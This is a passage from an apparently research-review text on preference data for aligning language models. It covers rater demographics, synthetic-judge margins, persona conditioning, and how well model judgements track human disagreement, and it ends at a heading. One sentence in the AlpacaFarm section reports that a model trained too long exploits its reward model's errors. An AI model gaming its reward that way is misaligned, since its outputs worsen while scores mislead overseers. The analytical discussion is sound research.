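Simpler decisions about the data also change the tuned model. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each of 1,761 answers, and their ratings differed about 85% of the time. The researchers then tuned seven language models with DPO on different versions of the data and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

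Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservative participants rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberal participants did, and Black participants as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. Training on ratings from liberal instead of conservative participants raised the emotional awareness score by 0.049, and training on ratings from White instead of Black participants raised it by 0.046.

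These differences show that the choice of raters affects the model, but not that one group's ratings produce a better model. Ratings from people who readily call an answer emotionally aware may do less to train the model away from mediocre answers. GPT-4o-mini's scores may also be closer to how the White and liberal participants judge emotional awareness. Those scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85% of the time, but separating these explanations would require Black and White participants to rate the outputs of both models. Raters also disagreed within each group, where alpha for toxicity was only between 0.33 and 0.44, so a model trained on one group's ratings still combines many different views.

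To test how the number of points on the rating scale affects training, Ali and colleagues merged points on the original five-point toxicity scale to make three-point and two-point versions. Training on the full scale reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untuned models, against 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. Participants never used the shorter scales, so the experiment measures the effect of discarding detail after collection, not the effect of asking a simpler question. The two-point version also left out all neutral ratings, so it had less data. The training algorithm made a larger difference. When the researchers trained for both toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by 0.020.

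The researchers also compared five ways of handling disagreement:

| Ratings kept for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first participant's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal. However, the rounded average did nearly as well, and it stores only one number per answer, which does not record how far people disagreed. Ratings of 1 and 5 have the same average as two ratings of 3. The information lost by taking the majority may therefore be mostly about how toxic an answer is overall.

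The methods also differed in how much training data they used. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 ratings, about three times as many as keeping one per answer. Keeping only unanimous answers left roughly 260 of the 1,761 answers, which could explain most of that method's poor result. The experiment measured a reduction in toxicity, so a model could score well by moving towards a single standard that many participants did not share.

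## Training on synthetic judgements that estimate disagreement

A developer who has only one human label per pair can keep that label and use a language model to estimate how contested each pair is. Padmakumar and colleagues collected ten synthetic judgements per pair and used them to set a margin term, so that the reward model would score the two answers further apart when the judgements agreed. Other projects have produced synthetic disagreement by mixing models, assigning personas or giving judges different criteria.

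### Open-ended prompts and near-identical answers

Padmakumar and colleagues sort pairs of answers along two dimensions of subjectivity. The first is whether the prompt has a single correct answer, like a sum, or many good ones, like a request for a reply to a friend who cancels dinner. The second is whether the two answers differ in substance or paraphrase each other. Padmakumar and colleagues expect a single annotator's label to be a poor guide to p* when several answers are correct or the two answers are hard to tell apart.

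Users can split evenly because they have opposite tastes or because few of them care which paraphrase they get. A method that uses only the vote count cannot distinguish these cases.

### Turning ten judgements into a margin

The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, was prompted to pick the better answer, meaning the factually correct one for questions and a helpful, harmless one for conversations. The prompt did not mention users or include instructions to imagine different people, so the ten votes differed only because of randomness in sampling the model's output.

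The sampling method, nucleus sampling, limited that randomness by drawing each word from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. If the model gave "A" a probability of 90% or more, that set contained only "A", so all ten votes went to A. The method therefore tends to erase small minorities.

If k of the n judgements favour A, the margin is

$$m=\frac{|k-n/2|}{n/2}$$

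A 5–5 vote gives a margin of 0, a 7–3 vote 0.4 and a unanimous vote 1. The human label still decides which answer is the winner $y_w$ and which is the loser $y_l$, and the loss becomes

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

Suppose the judgements split 9–1, so that m is 0.8, and the reward model scores the winner 1 point higher. The ordinary loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31. With the margin, it is −log σ(1 − 0.8), or 0.60. The slope is also about two-thirds steeper, so training pushes the scores apart more strongly.

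For a 5–5 vote, m is 0 and the loss is the ordinary one, so training still pushes the two scores apart even though the synthetic judgements suggest that users are evenly divided. A soft label of 0.5 would pull the scores back together, because its loss is lowest when they are equal. This table shows the force on the score gap when the gap is 1. Positive numbers widen the gap and negative numbers narrow it.

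| Synthetic vote for the winner | Margin | Loss with the margin | Force with the margin | Force with a soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 1.0 | 0.69 | +0.50 | +0.27 |
| 9–1 | 0.8 | 0.60 | +0.45 | +0.17 |
| 7–3 | 0.4 | 0.44 | +0.35 | −0.03 |
| 5–5 | 0 | 0.31 | +0.27 | −0.23 |

The margin thus treats contested pairs more gently than agreed ones, but only in relative terms.

The formula also does not account for which answer the synthetic judgements favoured. If the human annotator chose A and nine of the ten synthetic votes were for B, m is still 0.8, so training pushes the model harder towards A even though the votes suggest that most people would choose B. Dropping the absolute value and counting only votes for the human's choice would fix this. The margin would then be −0.8, and the loss at a gap of 1 would fall to 0.15.

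### What the margin does over many similar pairs

A reward model that pools similar pairs can recover p* from single labels if the annotators are a random draw from the users. A margin changes the result. If a share p of users prefer A, the expected loss at a score gap Δ is

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta-m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta-m)$$

Even if the synthetic votes matched the true shares exactly, the model would become somewhat overconfident. When users split 50–50, the margin is 0 and the model still learns to predict 50%. But the loss is lowest at a prediction of 74% when they split 70–30, and at 95% when they split 90–10.

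The margin may still help a reward model distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. It leaves the ideal gap at 0 for evenly split pairs and raises it from 2.20 to 2.91 for pairs that split 90–10. Reward models trained on human labels in MultiPref barely separated the two kinds of pair, so training with a larger difference between them could improve the correlation between predictions and vote shares, though with somewhat worse calibration.

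Padmakumar and colleagues took the idea from *Llama 2* (2023), in which Meta's researchers based the margin on how strongly human annotators preferred the winner. A small margin, from 0 for "negligibly better" to 1 for "significantly better", raised the reward model's average accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%. A margin three times as large helped most on the clearest pairs (80.7%, up from 79.1%) but slightly reduced accuracy on the closest ones. Both margins, especially the larger one, pushed scores towards two extremes, which is consistent with the overconfidence derived above. Meta dropped the margin from its next model because the benefit shrank as the dataset grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

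*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes another reward model, INF-ORM, which uses synthetic grades to weight the loss. GPT-4o judges whether the chosen answer is slightly better, better or much better, and training multiplies the ordinary loss by 1, 3 or 10 respectively. The developers call this multiplier a margin, but it makes clear-cut pairs count for more in training without requiring a wider gap between the two answers' scores. If similar pairs all have the same weight, the loss is still lowest when the predicted probability equals the true share p.

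### The test on 150 pairs

Padmakumar and colleagues trained a reward model with the margin on four datasets. They tested it on 25 pairs from each, plus 25 each from PRISM and UltraFeedback, which were not in its training data. Three annotators sorted the pairs by type and answered the question "If you asked 10 people, how many would prefer answer A". The average of their guesses served as the aggregate preference.

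The table compares the new model with a reward model from the Open Assistant project. The error is the average difference between the predicted and guessed shares.

| Test pairs | Number | Correlation, existing model | Correlation, with margin | Error, existing model | Error, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several correct answers | 106 | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.263 | 0.234 |
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.802 | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.158 |
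| Distinguishable answers | 124 | 0.640 | 0.686 | 0.244 | 0.219 |
| Paraphrases | 26 | 0.631 | 0.652 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| PRISM | 25 | 0.472 | 0.658 | 0.275 | 0.205 |
| UltraFeedback | 25 | 0.248 | 0.277 | 0.255 | 0.270 |
| OpenAI summaries | 25 | 0.468 | 0.585 | 0.274 | 0.207 |
| WebGPT | 25 | 0.677 | 0.637 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| InstructGPT-J | 25 | 0.573 | 0.544 | 0.315 | 0.319 |
| HH-RLHF | 25 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.114 | 0.108 |

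The model with the margin did better on prompts with several correct answers and about equally well on prompts with one. The largest gain was on PRISM. Correlation fell on WebGPT and InstructGPT-J, although the error on WebGPT improved. On UltraFeedback, correlation rose but the error got worse.

These subsets are small. The existing model's correlation of 0.472 on PRISM is based on 25 pairs, so it is compatible with a true value from about 0.09 to 0.73, a range that includes the new model's 0.658. Both models scored the same pairs, so the comparison between them is more precise than that range suggests, but Padmakumar and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

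The results support only half of the proposed taxonomy. The existing model was clearly worse on prompts with several correct answers than on those with one. Paraphrases were not clearly harder for it than other pairs, since the correlations were nearly equal and its error was lower on paraphrases. This is unsurprising because a reward model tends to give paraphrases similar scores, which is the right prediction when users have no preference between them.

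The reference shares are annotators' guesses about what other people would choose, not counts of actual choices. Padmakumar and colleagues consider guesses more reliable than three votes, and guesses can also be finer, since three votes can only give shares of 0, a third, two-thirds or 1. But three annotators may misjudge people unlike themselves. They may also judge how contested a pair is from the same visible cues as the language model, such as whether the question is a matter of opinion. The margin would then help to predict the guesses but not necessarily real votes.

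A larger problem is that the experiment does not isolate the effect of the margin. Padmakumar and colleagues downloaded the existing model but trained the new one themselves and chose the best of several learning rates. The fair baseline is a model trained in the same way with m set to 0. A constant margin on every pair would have tested whether the synthetic votes added anything, and a margin based on several human labels would have shown how much the method loses by using a language model. Without these comparisons, the gain could come from the training run, from having any margin at all, or from the estimates of disagreement.

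### How much one model disagrees with itself

The comparison with a constant margin matters because repeated judgements by one model usually agree. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) sampled 32 judgements per pair from Qwen-3-32B for more than 100,000 pairs on each of two tasks. On average, 91.9% of the judgements on a pair agreed with the majority for helpfulness and 88.1% for summaries, so a typical split was close to 9–1. If Llama's judgements agreed about as often, most pairs would have had a margin near 0.8, and the method would have been close to using a constant margin.

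These averages could hide a minority of pairs with nearly even votes, where the method would make a difference. But Banerjee and colleagues also shuffled the order of the answers between judgements, so some of the dissent they recorded may come from the judge favouring answers in a certain position rather than from differences in users' tastes. They wanted a stable verdict, so they kept only the majority winner for training.

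### Varying the model, the prompt and the noise

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulator for testing training methods cheaply, was an early attempt to produce more variation. It used a pool of 13 simulated annotators built from three OpenAI models, with five based on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on the older Davinci003. Their prompts differed in format, the number of worked examples and the number of pairs judged at once. Only two of the 13 were explicitly told to prefer long or short answers.

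For training, Dubois and colleagues also flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They measured variance as the rate at which one judgement differed from the majority of three others, and compared models trained on each kind of label. The last column shows how often people preferred the tuned model's answers to Davinci003's. Before preference tuning, the figure was 44%.

| Source of labels | Variance | Win rate after tuning |
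|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | 55% |
| 13 simulated annotators, no flips | 0.26 | – |
| 13 simulated annotators, a quarter of labels flipped | 0.43 | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | 50% |

The noise helped the simulator reproduce a problem that occurs with human feedback. When a language model trains for too long against a reward model fitted to human labels, its answers improve at first and then get worse, because it starts to exploit the reward model's errors. Labels from the noisy pool reproduced this pattern, but labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not, which made long training look better than it is. The simulator's rankings of training methods also had a correlation of 0.98 with rankings based on human feedback. However, the noise made the labels worse for training a model that people would use, and Dubois and colleagues recommend a single consistent annotator for that.

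AlpacaFarm's variance is a poor model of preference heterogeneity, however. If a share p of the pool prefers A, flipping a quarter of the labels changes the share to

$$0.75\,p+0.25\,(1-p)=0.25+0.5\,p$$

The flips turn a unanimous judgement into a 75–25 split, whether the question is a matter of taste or an arithmetic problem with one right answer. They turn a 7–3 split into 6–4. They add the most dissent where the annotators were unanimous and none where they were evenly divided.

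The total variance is not enough to determine this. If panel members had identical opinions on every pair and differed only because a quarter of their labels were flipped, one judgement would differ from the majority of three others 33% of the time, almost the same as the crowdworkers' 35%. The crowdworkers were also unusually uniform, because Dubois and colleagues kept only the 16 of 34 applicants who agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time.

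Within the pool, the underlying model was the largest source of variation, and annotators that used the same model clustered together despite their different prompts. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found the same pattern with newer methods, using 12 combinations of model and persona to label utterances. Kappa was between 0.68 and 0.90 when one model played different experts, but only between 0.48 and 0.64 when different models played the same expert. Adding models will therefore produce more disagreement than rewriting prompts. But users do not differ from one another in the way that GPT-4 differs from Davinci003, so the share of models that favour an answer has no obvious relation to the share of users who do.

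Disagreement between models might still help find contested items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how 13 models and human coders labelled texts. In the studies with more reliable coding, the models' average agreement with a held-out coder was about 0.89 on texts that the other coders labelled alike and 0.66 on texts they labelled differently. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match individuals less often where people disagree.

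### Personas invented from population statistics

Persona conditioning ties each synthetic judgement to a described person, so a developer can at least choose the mix of people. As *LLM-as-a-Demographic* points out, the method assumes that a model adopts the assigned perspective faithfully. Tests against real groups give mixed results.

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, created 1,586 personas that resemble the US population. They took basic attributes from individual census survey records, added personality traits from published statistics, drew values and quirks from a hand-made list, and had GPT-4 fill in details such as lifestyle. GPT-4 also rejected about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent. For prompts, the researchers used 3,868 questions from PRISM that GPT-4 classified as controversial. They assigned these to personas at random so that a model could not learn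 to guess a persona's background from the topic.

GPT-4 first answered each question without seeing a profile, then rewrote the answer to reflect a persona's values. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the winner in all 317,200 pairs. When GPT-4 later played the personas and judged the pairs, it picked the rewritten answer 96% of the time.

This design gives every persona a distinct preference by construction, but it does not record how 1,586 people would split between the same two answers, so it cannot provide an estimate of p* for a pair. Rewritten answers may also share features, such as more specific advice, and a reward model that recognises these features could predict the labels without using the persona.

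To check GPT-4's role-play, Castricato and colleagues asked 80 people to imitate 20 of the personas, four per persona. The kappa between their choices and GPT-4's was mostly 0.6 to 0.8. People and GPT-4 thus draw similar conclusions from the same description, but both could be relying on the same stereotypes, and the test did not include anyone who actually had the described background.

### Personas that start from people's answers

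Other projects replace invented details with real people's statements or choices. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries. They selected 100 respondents in each of 20 countries to match the national mix of sex, age and education. A language model read each respondent's profile and answers to a group of related questions, then wrote a realistic request, a reply that fits those answers and a contrasting reply. This produced about 500,000 synthetic preference pairs.

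The variation here comes mainly from the survey, and much of it remained after the answers were converted into synthetic pairs. A simple classifier correctly identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89.4% of the time using the survey answers and 78.0% of the time using the synthetic pairs, compared with 20% by chance. The typical distances between respondents within a country also changed little.

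To compare this approach with invented personas, Agarwal and colleagues tuned one model for India on pairs based on the survey and another on the same number of pairs based on PersonaHub, a large collection of synthetic personas. They measured how far each model's answers were from India's scores in GLOBE, an international study of cultural values. The survey-based pairs reduced the average error by 18.1%, while the PersonaHub pairs reduced it by 7.0%. This is fairly good evidence that real responses add information that a persona description lacks, although the comparison covers only one country's average values and a language model scored the answers.

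Agarwal and colleagues then tuned a separate model for each of five countries with DPO, and the models kept only about 18% of the variation between those countries' GLOBE profiles. Training the models to imitate the preferred replies kept 30%, so at least part of the loss came from DPO rather than the data. The survey respondents also never saw the replies. Someone who told an interviewer that family matters more than work may still dislike a chatbot that brings up family when asked about overtime.

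Past choices between answers are closer to what a preference dataset needs. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators judge pairs from HH-RLHF, with "neutral" as a valid answer, and then explain their reasoning while watching a replay of their session. Given up to eight of an annotator's earlier judgements, a language model predicted that person's verdicts on new pairs up to 9.9 percentage points more accurately than it did without any information about the annotator. Recorded reasoning helped most, while data on clicks and reading time often made predictions worse. The model had more trouble with people who often chose "neutral" and with those who often departed from the consensus, the group a developer would most want to represent.

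*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to infer a written persona from a user's choices. Adding these personas significantly improved a language-model judge but only slightly improved trained reward models. The method needs several choices from each person. It could produce a persona for about 26,000 of the 43,532 training entries in PRISM, but for only about 4,000 of the 23,025 in Chatbot Arena, where most visitors left too little data.

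These methods reduce the number of human labels a developer has to buy, but they still need some. They suit a dataset like Community Alignment, which records many choices per person. They would do little for an old dataset of anonymous binary labels, which is the kind the synthetic margin was meant for.

### Judges with different criteria

Judges can also disagree because they are told to look for different things. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) gave each of ten language-model judges a different rubric, such as truthfulness, clarity, conciseness or creativity. They then trained small models to combine the ten scores into a prediction of how much a person would like an answer.

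A split between such judges is easy to interpret. If the truthfulness judge gives an answer a high score and the conciseness judge gives it a low one, the answer is probably accurate and long. To estimate p* from this split, a developer still has to know how many users care more about accuracy than conciseness. Counting the judges' scores as votes would make the estimate depend on which rubrics someone chose to write, because ten rubrics do not represent ten equally large groups of people.

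Sprejer and colleagues learned the weights from data, but one large Llama model simulated the people, using 14 personas that included a child, a professor and a chief executive. For each of 2,000 answers, they used the score of one randomly chosen persona as the target. The best combination explained 57.8% of the variance in these scores, compared with 49.8% for a simple average of the judges. Fitting a straight line to that average explained 54.4%, so more than half of the gain came from rescaling.

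When the target was instead the average score of all 14 personas, a learned combination explained 69.5% of the variance. This figure is higher because averaging removes the personas' disagreements, which makes the target easier to predict. A developer who chose the target by this measure would discard the disagreement that the personas were supposed to supply. Separate models for each persona explained from 44.2% of the variance, for the child, to 69.3%, for the student, so the same ten rubrics captured some simulated tastes much better than others.

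### Adding synthetic ratings to human ones

Developers might use synthetic judgements to fill gaps in human data. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks et al., 2025) tested this with DEM-MoE, a model that predicts how a particular annotator will rate a text. The model contains several small networks, called experts, and a gate that selects two or three of them based on the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic group. Similar annotators can therefore share experts, while groups that judge differently can use separate ones.

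The human data were individual ratings of offensiveness, politeness, toxicity, the safety of chatbot conversations and the quality of doctors' communication with patients. Xu and colleagues produced synthetic ratings by telling language models to adopt a demographic persona, reason briefly and give a score. They compared these ratings with a baseline that always predicts the dataset's average rating. The table shows the average error for Llama-3.3-70B, the best model overall. The safety ratings used a three-point scale and the others used a five-point scale.

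| Dataset | Always predict the average | Llama with personas |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.815 | 0.778 |
| Politeness | 0.846 | 0.933 |
| Safety | 0.829 | 0.488 |
| Doctors' communication | 0.873 | 1.015 |
| Toxicity | 1.045 | 0.927 |

On politeness and doctors' communication, the synthetic ratings were less accurate than predicting the same number for every text and rater. Always predicting the median would give an error at least as low as that baseline's. Xu and colleagues nevertheless call the alignment moderate and useful for filling gaps. They did not test Llama without a persona, so its successes may come from assessing the text well rather than from representing different groups.

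They then tried three ways of blending the two sources. One trained DEM-MoE on synthetic ratings first and human ratings afterwards. Another mixed them and treated all ratings equally. The last mixed them but gave each synthetic rating a weight,

$$w=A\times\frac{1}{T}\times\frac{1}{P}$$

where A is higher if the language model predicts the persona's demographic groups accurately, T is its error for people with a similar combination of attributes, and P is how common that combination is. If accuracy is equal, a persona from a combination that makes up 2% of annotators counts ten times as much as one from a combination that makes up 20%. This gives rare perspectives more influence, but A and T are also least certain for rare combinations, because few real ratings are available to check them.

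No blend of human and synthetic ratings worked best on every dataset. Mixing helped most on offensiveness and safety, where human raters disagreed a lot and Llama had beaten the baseline. It gave little or no benefit on politeness and none on doctors' communication, where Llama had not. On the offensiveness and safety datasets, adding personas at random helped more than choosing them to represent typical and dissenting views. This pattern suggests comparing synthetic ratings with a constant prediction on a small sample of human ratings before adding them. Xu and colleagues advise using synthetic ratings sparingly on personal subjects such as medical care, and never as a substitute for the people concerned.

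*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, also reports that training smaller models on label distributions generated by a language model gave inconsistent results, even when the language model was given explanations from human experts.

Banerjee and colleagues found no advantage in mixing human and synthetic pairs for preference tuning. They divided a budget of $13,000 between human pairs at an estimated $1.30 each and synthetic pairs at one or two cents. Even with 95% of the money spent on human pairs, there were about seven synthetic helpfulness pairs for every human one. Across nearly all models and both tasks, the mixtures had a lower average win rate than the better of the two pure sources. With Llama-3.1-8B on summaries, models trained on mixtures won between 52% and 56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.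 A language model judged these comparisons, which may bias the results towards synthetic training data, and the win rate measures only the average quality of the answers. A mixture could have a lower win rate and still better predict how users will disagree, but nobody has yet tested this on pairs with enough human votes to tell.

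## How closely synthetic judgements match the spread of human ones

### Uncertainty about an answer and disagreement between people

A language model that judges the same pair of answers ten times may split its verdicts because it can't determine which answer is correct. On a difficult sum, for example, it might pick each answer five times, although everyone who checks the arithmetic will agree. Its verdicts can also be unanimous when people disagree. With the two replies to the friend who cancelled dinner, a model could correctly predict that seven in ten users prefer the blunt reply and still pick that reply every time it is asked which is better. That is a sensible way to answer the question, but the resulting vote of ten to none is a poor estimate of p*.

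Developers can avoid the second problem by asking the model what proportion of annotators would choose a label. Ni and colleagues compared this method with asking the model for the most likely human label ten times and counting its answers. They tested both in 120 matched settings that covered hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. The stated proportions were closer to the human vote shares in 92.5% of settings on randomly chosen items, and in 98% on items that divided annotators. Counting repeated answers was usually better for picking the majority label, but these results are evidence against using it to estimate disagreement, as Padmakumar and colleagues did when they based a margin on ten synthetic judgements.

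A model can be good at estimating how often its own answers are right but poor at predicting how people's judgements will split. Ni and colleagues found reasoning models worse at predicting the split on contested items, though they note that other researchers found these models better at estimating their own accuracy.

### Weak correlations on individual items

If a judge model's uncertainty reflected human disagreement, its verdicts would be most spread out on the items that divide people most. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested this in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They calculated the standard deviation of a model's judgements directly from the probability it gave to each possible verdict or score, without sampling. They then calculated the rank correlation between this standard deviation and the spread of human judgements on 961 pairs from MT-Bench,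 a set of test questions with answers from several chatbots, and 1,000 rated answers from HelpSteer2. The table shows the results when the models gave a judgement without first writing out their reasoning.

| What the model judged | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, a score for each answer separately | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| MT-Bench, scores for both answers together | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MT-Bench, a choice between the answers | 0.27 | −0.04 |
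| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| HelpSteer2, correctness | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| HelpSteer2, complexity | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | −0.01 | 0.01 |

These correlations are weak. If both kinds of spread were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.27 would mean that, for two pairs chosen at random, the one that divided people more would also have the more uncertain verdict about 59% of the time.

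Some of the weakness comes from the human data. The MT-Bench pairs had only 2.6 votes each on average, which limits how high the correlation could be. If the true vote shares were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and nobody voted for a tie, even a perfect forecast of each split would have a rank correlation of only about 0.31 with the disagreement between two voters, and 0.43 with the disagreement among three. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.27 looks stronger when compared with these limits than with 1.

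However, the small number of votes cannot explain the zero correlations for complexity and verbosity, because the same annotators supplied all the HelpSteer2 ratings and disagreed about as much on each quality. Wang and colleagues also found no correlation on HelpSteer2-Preference, in which annotators compared two answers directly. The order of the answers strongly affected both models' judgements on that dataset. This result is the most discouraging because HelpSteer2-Preference most resembles the datasets developers use for preference tuning.

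Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, found equally weak correlations with newer models. They asked four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to label the emotion in each of 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times. Three to five people had already labelled each comment. For all four models, the entropy of the model's labels had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.24 with the entropy of the human labels. A much smaller classifier trained on human labels from the same collection reached 0.47. This suggests that the human disagreement was more predictable than the four models' correlations indicate, though any overlap between the classifier's training comments and the 2,000 test comments would inflate its result.

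Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made the models' answers more random and brought all four models' label distributions closer to the human ones, but GPT-5.4-mini's entropy correlation stayed at about 0.21. The added randomness increased disagreement without concentrating it more on the comments that people disagreed about.

Training on human labels does not always help either. Ni and colleagues trained two small models to predict the vote shares in HelpSteer2, and the variance of their predictions barely correlated with the variance of the human votes (0.00 and 0.02). The best large model, which had no such training, reached 0.23. A comment may show emotion more clearly than two chatbot answers show why readers disagree about them. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 were similarly poor at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed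 on.

### Reasoning before a verdict and before an estimate

A judge model's verdicts become less spread out when it writes out its reasoning first. When GPT-4o chose between MT-Bench answers, the average standard deviation of its verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.114 without written reasoning to 0.012 with it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model committing to one line of argument. Its accuracy on pairs where the human voters were unanimous rose slightly, from 85.9% to 87.3%, but its squared error in predicting the average human vote also rose, from 0.101 to 0.136, so it estimated p* less accurately.

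Ni and colleagues found the opposite effect when they asked models for the share of annotators who would choose a label. For ordinary chat models, written reasoning reduced the error in 72% of comparisons on random items and in 70% on contested ones. The two results are compatible because a model reasoning towards a proportion can consider why some people would choose each label, without having to settle on one as it would for a verdict.

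Models trained specifically to reason matched the spread of human judgements less well than chat models did, but only on items with a lot of disagreement. Developers train these reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller variants with chat models that had the same starting point but were trained on human feedback instead. On contested items, where between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority, the reasoning models came closer to the human shares in only 18% of 50 comparisons. On random items, they came closer in 62%.

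For the contested pairs in HelpSteer2, the average error was 0.272 for chat models that answered immediately, 0.202 for chat models that reasoned first and 0.240 for the reasoning models. Forcing the reasoning models to reason for longer rarely helped. Adding five worked examples to the prompt did not reduce the error on HelpSteer2 in any of 15 settings.

Ni and colleagues read 40 cases from the hate speech and emotion data in which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart made different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model considered people's different backgrounds. This fits the idea that training on problems with one right answer teaches a model to look for one. The sample is small, though, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current reasoning models may do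 better.

None of the models did well on the contested HelpSteer2 pairs in absolute terms. At least a third of annotators were in the minority on each pair, so always predicting 50% would give an error of at most 0.167, while the best large model had an average error of 0.180. Contested items are a poor test by themselves because a model that predicts an even split everywhere will score well on them. The two small models trained on HelpSteer2 votes had the lowest errors on these pairs (0.094 and 0.109), even though they could not identify which pairs in a random sample were contested.

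### Whose judgements a model reproduces by default

A model that predicts the overall split badly may still predict some people's judgements better than others'. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with 23 open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and workplace emails for politeness, each on a five-point scale. The results may not carry over fully to preference data, because these are judgements of single texts rather than choices between chatbot answers.

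The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the five ratings with the ratings from each demographic group. Their similarity score, based on Earth Mover's Distance, is 1 for a perfect match, and a difference of 0.25 equals one step on the rating scale.

When given no information about the rater, all the base models (versions without instruction tuning) and most of the instruction-tuned ones were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. The average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 (about a third of a step) for base models and 0.047 (about a fifth) for tuned models. Every model was closer to people with a college degree than to those with less education or a graduate degree. Gender made almost no difference. Most base models were closest to the oldest annotators, and most tuned models were closest to the youngest.

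Sampling error alone could make a small group look badly represented, because each text had about six ratings in total and such a group might contribute only one or two. When Occhipinti and colleagues matched the number of raters, the gaps shrank, but the groups stayed in the same order for the tuned models and most base models. A developer who uses a model as a generic annotator is therefore probably giving some groups' judgements more weight than others', though the gaps are a fraction of a rating step.

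### Profiles that move a model away from the group

Persona conditioning is supposed to correct this default. Occhipinti and colleagues added a profile to the prompt, such as "Black" or "woman", and measured whether the model's prediction moved closer to that group's ratings. It did for 10 of 11 base models. Of the 12 tuned models, the kind developers use as judges, five improved, two did not change and five got worse.

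Profiles had an average effect close to zero for tuned models, but they brought predictions closer to White annotators and men and moved them further from Black and Asian annotators and women. The declines were largest for offensiveness ratings, where similarity fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women. For politeness ratings, similarity did not fall for any minority group.

Occhipinti and colleagues summarise this as benefiting majority groups and harming minority groups. That description fits race better than education, since profiles helped for people who had not been to college and hurt for people with graduate degrees.

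A faithful profile would shift the model's rating by as much as the group's ratings differ from everyone else's. The table compares that shift with the actual difference for offensiveness ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1.

| Group | Group's average rating minus everyone's | Shift in tuned models' rating after adding the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
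| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The profile for Black annotators exaggerated a real difference by about half, and the profile for women introduced a difference where almost none existed. A stereotype that these groups take offence more easily would produce both errors.

Whether a profile improves the match also depends on how the model rates without it. On offensiveness, raising a tuned model's ratings tended to move them away from the human ones, so the profiles that raised ratings most did the most harm. On politeness, models started far too low, at 0.38 against a human average of 0.58, and profiles tended to improve the match by raising their ratings. But only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed. Most of the improvement came from correcting the models' general tendency to rate politeness too low, which a single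 instruction to rate emails as more polite might also have done. Developers who find that personas improve accuracy should therefore check whether the wrong persona improves it just as much.

A profile can also hide disagreement within a group. One of the four women who rated the Reddit comment in the earlier example gave it the highest rating for offensiveness. When given a woman's profile, Llama 70B assigned almost no probability to that rating and 84% to the lowest.

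Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may cause the uneven effects, because the base versions of the same models moved towards every group. Tuned models also concentrate their probability on one or two ratings, which can distort a distance measure. But when they compared only the most common ratings, profiles still helped the base models and not the tuned ones.

### Findings that seem to conflict

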